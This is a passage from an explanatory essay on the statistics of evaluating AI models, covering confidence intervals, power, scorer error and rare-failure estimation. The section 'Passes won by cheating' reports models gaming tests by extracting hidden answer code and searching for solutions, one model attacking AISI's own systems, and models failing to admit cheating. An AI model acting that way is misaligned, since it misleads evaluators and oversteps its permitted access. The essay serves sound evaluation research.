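Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and scored a small model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual standard-error formula did not account for this increase, and its 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time. Miller had already found standard errors three times too small on DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text.

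A tester can correct for clustering after the run, but this works badly with few clusters, because ten templates provide little information about how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened the intervals to match, which brought them close to 95% coverage for scores based on single attempts. It is even better to avoid clustering in the first place, so if the retailer can run 300 scenarios, it should write as many different stories as possible.

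Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster, so a report has to state what it counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card does not report how many of those responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate a rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

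If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Reporting only the lower figure would make the model look safer than the evidence allows. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the true total was probably more than 4. Kaur looked at nine safety disclosures by leading developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave the information needed to adjust for clustering.

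### Comparing two systems

Now suppose a new version of the assistant scores 93% on the same 200 questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_{old}^2 + SE_{new}^2} = \sqrt{2.1^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

so a gain of 3 points could easily be luck. But both versions answered the same questions, and a paired comparison makes use of this by looking at the difference on each question. The new version has six fewer failures, which could have come about in several ways:

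| Questions fixed | Questions newly broken | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 points | 0.6 to 5.4 points |
| 16 | 10 | 3 points | −2.0 to 8.0 points |

In the first case, the new version is probably better, because if the two versions were equally good, all six changes would go the same way only 3% of the time. In the second case, the retailer can't tell whether it has improved, and should read the ten new failures before releasing anything. Someone who saw only the scores of 90% and 93% couldn't tell these cases apart.

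A tester should work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Power is the probability that an evaluation will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the difference to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. With Miller's illustrative value of *V* = 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. This assumes that repeated runs have averaged away the randomness of the answers. If each model answers once, and success rates are spread evenly as in Miller's earlier example, *V* is 4/9 and the number rises to about 3,900. With only 198 questions, the smallest difference that the evaluation could reliably detect would be about 13 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

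Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both kinds of variance on real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, random variation in answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models typically needs to be 11 points to be statistically significant when each model is run once. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, and the analysis does not adjust for clustering, so the gains could be smaller for a safety suite with many similar prompts.

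Changes in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per version. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 23% chance of detecting that change. So a developer who halves the rate of forbidden promises usually won't get clear confirmation from a suite of a few hundred scenarios, and could just as easily miss a doubling.

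### What an average hides

The erratic and patchy assistants both score 90%, but they are very different to rely on. If the erratic one tries the same task eight times, the chance that it succeeds every time is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

The patchy assistant succeeds on all eight attempts at 90% of the tasks and fails every attempt at the rest. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks, and pass@*k* is the probability that at least one does. The erratic assistant, which has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, has a pass^8 of 43% and a pass@8 of almost 100%. The patchy assistant scores 90% on both.

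Which assistant is better depends on the job. A programmer who can check each answer and try again would prefer the erratic assistant. A retailer whose customers act on the first reply gains nothing from later attempts, and would probably find the patchy assistant easier to repair or restrict because it fails on the same questions every time.

To estimate pass^*k*, a tester runs each task *m* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

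$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten runs of a task, for example, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so that task contributes 50% to pass^5. Bjarnason and colleagues report these figures for two agents. The last column shows what pass^5 would be if each agent had the same chance of success on every task:

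| Agent | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents are partly patchy, because they reliably solve far more tasks than an erratic agent with the same score would. They are also partly erratic. For example, DeepSWE-preview solved fewer than half as many tasks in all five attempts as its average score might suggest.

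The kind of task also affects how much of the variation in scores comes from repeated attempts at the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST found that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another.

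An agent's score on a long task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, reports that one agent scored between 0 and 0.679 on the same task, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each run. On another task, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them could not repeat it. Agents make more decisions in long tasks and so have more chances to go wrong early, which means a tester learns very little from a single run.

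### Errors by the scorer

A more precise score is not more accurate if the scorer is wrong. Suppose the retailer uses a language model to mark the 200 answers. It correctly rejects 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If *r* is the assistant's true failure rate, the share of answers that the scorer rejects is

$$0.80\,r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

The scorer rejected 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%. Setting the expression equal to 0.10 gives

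$$r = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} \approx 0.067$$

so the corrected score is 93.3% instead of 90%. The correction can also go the other way. If the scorer rejected only 1% of right answers, the true failure rate would be 11.4% and the corrected score 88.6%.

The correction makes the score less precise. Dividing by 0.75 raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.8 points, even if the retailer knows the scorer's error rates exactly. In practice, people have to estimate those rates by marking some answers themselves. If they mark 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the standard error grows to about 3.9 points, almost twice the original. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that makes a related correction by combining many verdicts from a model with a smaller number from people. It cites evidence that the correction performs poorly with very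 few human verdicts.

Scorer errors also affect a clean run. If the refund scorer misses 20% of forbidden promises, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 passes rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. If it falsely flags 1% of acceptable replies, an assistant that never breaks the rule would still appear to fail about three times in 300.

A model that marks answers can also give the same answer different marks. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that at Airbnb, the same scorer's results moved by about 1% between runs on identical data, while engineers were looking for improvements of only 1% to 3%. Some of Airbnb's tests compared answers with reference answers written by a model, and about three-quarters of those references changed each time the engineers regenerated them. The company now stores and reuses each reference and verdict, so identical answers always get identical marks. This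 makes comparisons steadier but preserves any mistakes in the stored verdicts. Saberidokht notes that a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't solve this either, because it selects the scorer's most common verdict, whether or not that is correct.

Defects in the tasks can also make a score inaccurate. Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark in which agents do technical work by typing commands into a computer. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including incomplete checks of the result and outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking barely changed. Such defects may therefore have little effect on a comparison between agents but make an absolute claim, such as "the agent completes 60% of these tasks", badly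 wrong.

### Noise from the test computers

An agent works inside a computer that the tester provides, and that computer's memory and speed can change the agent's score. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how they ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest.

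This difference had two causes. At the strictest setting, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system shut down the agent's workspace after a brief rise in memory use. Tripling the allowance reduced these errors to 2.1% but did not clearly raise the score, since most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors to 0.5% and raised the score by almost 4 more points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, some models installed large statistical packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit.

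Generous limits therefore make the test more reliable up to a point, and beyond that they make it easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on leaderboards for coding agents unless the testers have published and matched their settings. A confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because every trial in an evaluation usually runs under the same limits. More trials would only give a more precise score under those limits.

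Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. They also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8. Users can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. Testers must rerun the agents when the first number changes, need only rescore the old runs when the second changes, and can keep the old results when the third changes. The retailer could use the same system whenever it edits its scenarios or its scorer.

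### Passes won by cheating

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work, as when models in Liu and Han's early runs downloaded the published fix. Such passes raise the score even if the scorer applies its rule perfectly. If a suite recorded 180 passes out of 200 and 5% of those passes came from cheating, counting them as failures would lower the score from 90% to 85.5%, just below the original score's 95% interval.

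The organisation METR (2026), which tests new models, met an extreme case when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

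| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the trials with cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 5-to-40-hour interval describes the uncertainty under one counting rule, and changing the rule moved the estimate far outside it.

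These adjustments also depend on finding the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden code, within set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. One model, given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

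AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the transcripts, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. It expects this kind of checking to become less effective as models improve.

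## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Even a deterministic program's failures look random in use, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) therefore uses probability theory to analyse software failures. One of its examples is an aircraft's flight-control system, which processes ten or more inputs a second.

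The same arithmetic that limited the retailer's 300 trials also limits tests of ordinary software if every input has the same chance of causing a failure, because the chance of at least one failure is one minus the chance of no failures.

Engineers usually want life-critical systems to have a failure probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> on missions of 1 to 10 hours. A system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failing on a 10-hour flight would fail about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure:

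| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also give only a crude estimate of the rate. The testers would need about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> hours without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and are quick to test. If a system handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. The refund assistant can benefit from faster testing too, although a flight-control system can't. The assistant's conversations are separate, so the retailer can simulate thousands at once without waiting for customers. The retailer is limited by how many conversations it can afford to run and score.

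Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

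### What a failure-free period says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should expect after a long period without a failure. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. It has a probability of *e*<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup> of running for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. If the tester starts with no reason to prefer one value of *λ* to another, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of each value proportional to that probability. Scaling the total to 1 gives a density of *t*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then the average of *e*<sup>−λt</sup> over all possible rates:

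$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester should give the program an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

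The same reasoning applies to conversations. If the retailer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after 300 passes the chance that the next *m* conversations all pass is 301/(301 + *m*). That is 50% for the next 300, 3% for the next 10,000 and 0.03% for a month of one million conversations.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked out what an engineer would need to believe before testing. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the engineer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One starting belief that gives this result already puts the chance at 46%, so the thousand hours of testing raise it by only four percentage points.

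A good record with earlier products helps, but less than one might expect. If all ten systems produced by a development method met the required standard, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 92% chance of meeting it. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

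Some 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that its basic message was still right, although much faster and cheaper computers had made far longer tests possible. With more tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test software and the oracle are trustworthy. For example, if the retailer simulated three million conversations and its scorer wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000, people would have to read about 300 false alarms.

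Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had shown only how much testing a given claim needs at a given level of confidence, and had left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit on the failure probability anyone could demonstrate, often 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>. Meanwhile, the demands on software had grown. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> each time it had to act, and the figure for a newer reactor design was 10<sup>−9</sup>.

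Some engineers had used the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software on the basis of good development practice, without stating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They thought that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in a system, a probability that shows this is useful to the people who must decide whether to accept the risk.

### How risk builds up with use

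Such strict requirements seem more reasonable given how much people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, there is about a 10% chance that it will fail somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

The refund assistant will have a million conversations a month, so it can have a very low failure rate and still fail regularly:

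| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials are all clean | Expected failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 |

If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the retailer's test would almost certainly show no failures, and a test 30 times as large would show none about 91% of the time. Yet the assistant would make about ten forbidden promises a month, and the chance of a month without any would be about 1 in 22,000.

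The clean run's upper bound of 0.99% would allow about 9,900 forbidden promises a month. To lower the bound to one a month, the retailer would need about three million clean trials. For at least a 95% chance of a month without a failure, the true rate would have to be below about 1 in 20 million. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 58 million clean trials, or nearly five years of the retailer's traffic.

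Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failure can do. The retailer might accept ten mistaken $400 promises a month, which would cost it up to $4,000, but the same failure rate would be intolerable if one failure could kill someone.

### Forecasting the worst conversations

A plain count of passes hides the differences in risk between scenarios. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to recover this information. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For the refund assistant, this is the *f*(*x*) of the earlier sections. Their method has five steps:

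1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same population as the queries in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
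5. Extend the line to much smaller shares, such as one query in a million, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The far tail of many distributions has one of a few standard shapes, one of which is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the retailer finds that one scenario in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the scenarios become ten times rarer:

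| Share of scenarios | Failure probability is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The retailer could then expect the worst conversation in a typical month to have about a 5% chance of ending in a forbidden promise.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, with requests for harmful information about 19 subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. On average, though, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts,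 the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average.

For safety, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts are a clear improvement, but a developer who relied on them would still be falsely reassured about a third of the time.

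Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. But a real user might get the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. These forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the behaviour was much more common. If every refund scenario had a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, 100 samples of each would almost always contain no failures, and the retailer would have no points to fit a line to.

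The method also assumes that risk increases smoothly towards the worst queries. If an assistant failed only when a customer used one unusual phrase, every scenario without that phrase would have a risk score of zero, and the forecast could not predict the failure. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, did not study changes in the kind of query, and gave no margins of error for individual forecasts.

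*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that forecasts of its highest risks become more accurate. This could make testing more useful, though a more predictable model is not necessarily safer.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Measuring a very small elicitation probability is expensive, because most samples contain no failure. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing samples from an altered system that fails more often, and then giving each failure a smaller weight. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the real assistant gives reply *y*, and *Q*(*y*) the probability that the altered one does. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the reply breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* replies from the altered assistant, the estimated failure rate of the real one is

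$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Suppose the real assistant breaks the rule in 1 of 100,000 replies to a certain customer. The retailer alters a copy of the assistant so that every forbidden reply is 10,000 times as likely, which makes the copy break the rule 10% of the time. In 1,000 replies, the copy produces about 100 failures, and the retailer weights each by 1/10,000 to correct for the alteration. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the real rate. Sampling the real assistant directly would take about 100,000 replies, on average, to produce one failure.

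This works only if the altered copy fails in all the ways the real assistant does. Suppose half of the real failures are blunt ("I'll refund you $400") and half are vague ("you'll get it all back"). The copy makes blunt promises 10% of the time but vague ones only once in a million replies. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the retailer would see no vague promises and would estimate half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single vague promise would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 500 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but almost every result is too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

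Researchers have found several ways to build the altered system. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a fixed vector to the numbers a model computes internally, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They then blend in the original model's probabilities so that no weight becomes too extreme.

To check their estimates, Angell and colleagues also sampled five open models directly, 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one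 safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.

The wording of the requests also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the most harmful of 25 rewrites raised Qwen2.5 7B's estimated failure probability from 0.02% to 45%.

Yang and colleagues build the altered system by training the model to make the event more likely, and they limit the change when the sampling weights become unstable. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In one group, the event was that certain tokens appeared in the output. For the rarest events in this group, the method, including training, needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling would have used.

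The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the estimate was 1 in 100 million, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. That may still be enough to judge whether a million conversations a month are likely to produce a failure.

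Testers can also alter the choice of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems in which a program varies the names and numbers. They calculated that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 1 in a million by ordinary sampling would take about 10 million runs. But the failures were not spread evenly. On one problem template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method uses an initial sample to find such patterns, then draws more problems of the kind that fail and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

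Kim and colleagues found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test would probably miss. They counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong. The failure rates they measured were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, higher than the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" (99.999%) in the paper's title. They had to leave out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to learn from. The retailer, with no failures in 300 trials, would have the same difficulty.

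### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester can also break one very unlikely event into several that are fairly likely. Suppose the retailer has a scorer that rates from 0 to 10 how close each conversation came to a forbidden promise. It simulates 1,000 conversations and keeps the 100 that came closest. It makes small changes to those to produce 900 new ones that come at least as close, and again keeps the closest 100 of the resulting 1,000. After three such selections, it finds that 10% of the current conversations break the rule. The estimated failure rate is

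$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000, from a total of 3,700 conversations. Sampling directly, the retailer would have had a 69% chance of seeing no failure at all in that many.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer. They need only the model's answers, so they could test commercial models. For prompts made of tokens selected by one random procedure, they estimated that GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 0.03% of the time, both at high reasoning settings. Changing the procedure moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and they say that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

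This method is easy to apply to answer length, since an answer of 5,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 500. Many failures have no such scale. A customer's request may get a firm refusal in one conversation and a full promise in the next, with no intermediate response for the tester to select.

Other researchers select among answers while the model is still generating them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and repeatedly move the sampling budget to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal state. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues compared that paper's sampling method with their own, and the paper's method found no examples of events with probabilities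 below about 1 in 100,000.

The four methods with the clearest figures have quite different requirements:

| Method | Rarest probabilities estimated | Cost or reported saving | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The model's weights, and a reliable judge |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing below 1 in 10 million | The model's weights, and a signal to train on |
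| Kim and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | Up to 156 times fewer runs | Inputs built from a list of variables, and some observed failures |
| Eshra and colleagues | About 1 in 4,000 | Up to 3,700 runs | A scale of severity, and a chosen distribution of prompts |

An 800-fold saving would cut the refund assistant's 58 million trials to about 73,000, but there is little reason yet to expect the saving to carry over. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 2.6 billion weights and estimated the risk for one fixed prompt at a time, whereas the retailer has to cover every kind of customer.

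If its assumptions hold, the upper bound on the failure rate from a test run with no failures covers every form of failure. An estimate from importance sampling, however, can be far too low if the search misses one way of failing, and this may not be apparent from the result.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several estimators on very small language models, using reference probabilities that earlier researchers had obtained from about four billion random inputs. For the rarest events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which would look like perfect safety to a developer. Another method consistently overestimated the risk. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of selection in stages, was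 less biased, but its estimates varied more. They conclude that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so someone checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

### Failures that take several steps

Some harmful outcomes require a series of successes. To cheat the retailer out of a large sum, a fraudster might have to convince the assistant that an order exists, that the goods arrived broken, that a manager has approved a refund, and that it should promise the money. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI agents also involve long tasks that agents very rarely complete, so researchers often divide a task into milestones, set up the situation at the start of each one, and let the agent try it a few times.

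If every try fails, the result looks reassuring. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what it shows about an agent that can keep trying after deployment. They reanalyse a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided tries at each of four milestones. The target is a chance of at most 1 in 100 that the agent ever completes the task, at 97.5% confidence. The number of attempts for which the test supports this claim depends on what happens after a failure:

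| After a failed attempt | To finish, the agent needs | Attempts certified |
|---|---|---|
| It loses all progress | Four successes in a row | 169 |
| It keeps all progress | Four successes in total | 10 |

An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task.

Both numbers come from the same 40 failures. If the agent's chance of success is *p* at every milestone, it fails all 40 tries with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, which equals 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. The chances may differ between milestones, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that equal chances are the worst case for both calculations.

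If the agent loses its progress, it needs four successes in a row, and any particular four attempts all succeed with probability 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.00006. A run of four can end at any of *B* − 3 places among *B* attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most

$$(B-3)\times 0.00006$$

This stays below 1 in 100 up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

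If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the four successes can come at any time. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10. In 169 attempts, the same agent would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing the task. A report that gave only the 40 failures would omit the most important fact, which is whether the agent keeps its progress.

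The amount of testing needed also grows very differently in the two cases. Suppose a developer wants to allow a million attempts at a four-milestone task and be 97.5% confident, as before, that the chance of completion is below 1 in 10,000. About 1,200 failed tries are enough if failure erases all progress, but about 16 million are needed if the agent keeps its progress.

If every conversation starts afresh, the fraudster has to succeed at all four steps in a single conversation. But if the assistant writes "manager approval confirmed" in the customer's file, the fraudster can hang up and continue from there the next day. The retailer might not notice which of these cases it is in.

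All of these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the assumption, and so might one that reaches a milestone in an easier situation than the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route.

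A hidden common cause can make the independence assumption false even if the average chances are right. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both if a system has a weak password and neither if it doesn't. If one system in ten has a weak password, separate tests on fresh systems would show a 10% chance of success at each milestone. Multiplying these chances suggests that an agent with one attempt at each milestone passes both 1% of the time, but the true figure is 10%.

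## Do results on a test set hold in deployment?

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues had to assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test. The retailer makes a similar assumption whenever it applies its 300 passes to real customers. Suppose its assistant always follows the refund rule when a customer writes in one language, and always breaks it when a customer mixes two. The engineers wrote every scenario in English, but a tenth of real customers mix languages:

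| Kind of conversation | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Two languages | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0%** | **10%** |

Every trial will pass, however many the retailer runs. Three million trials without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million. That bound would be correct for conversations like the test scenarios, but in real use the assistant would still make 100,000 forbidden promises a month.

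Kaur gives the general version of this argument. Conversations that go wrong can be an arbitrarily small share of the test and still make up almost all of real use. A run with no failures therefore bounds the average failure rate on the test distribution, but not the rate in deployment unless the tester assumes a link between the two.

One possible link is that no kind of conversation is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test. If *T*(*x*) and *R*(*x*) are the shares of conversation *x* in the test and in real use, then

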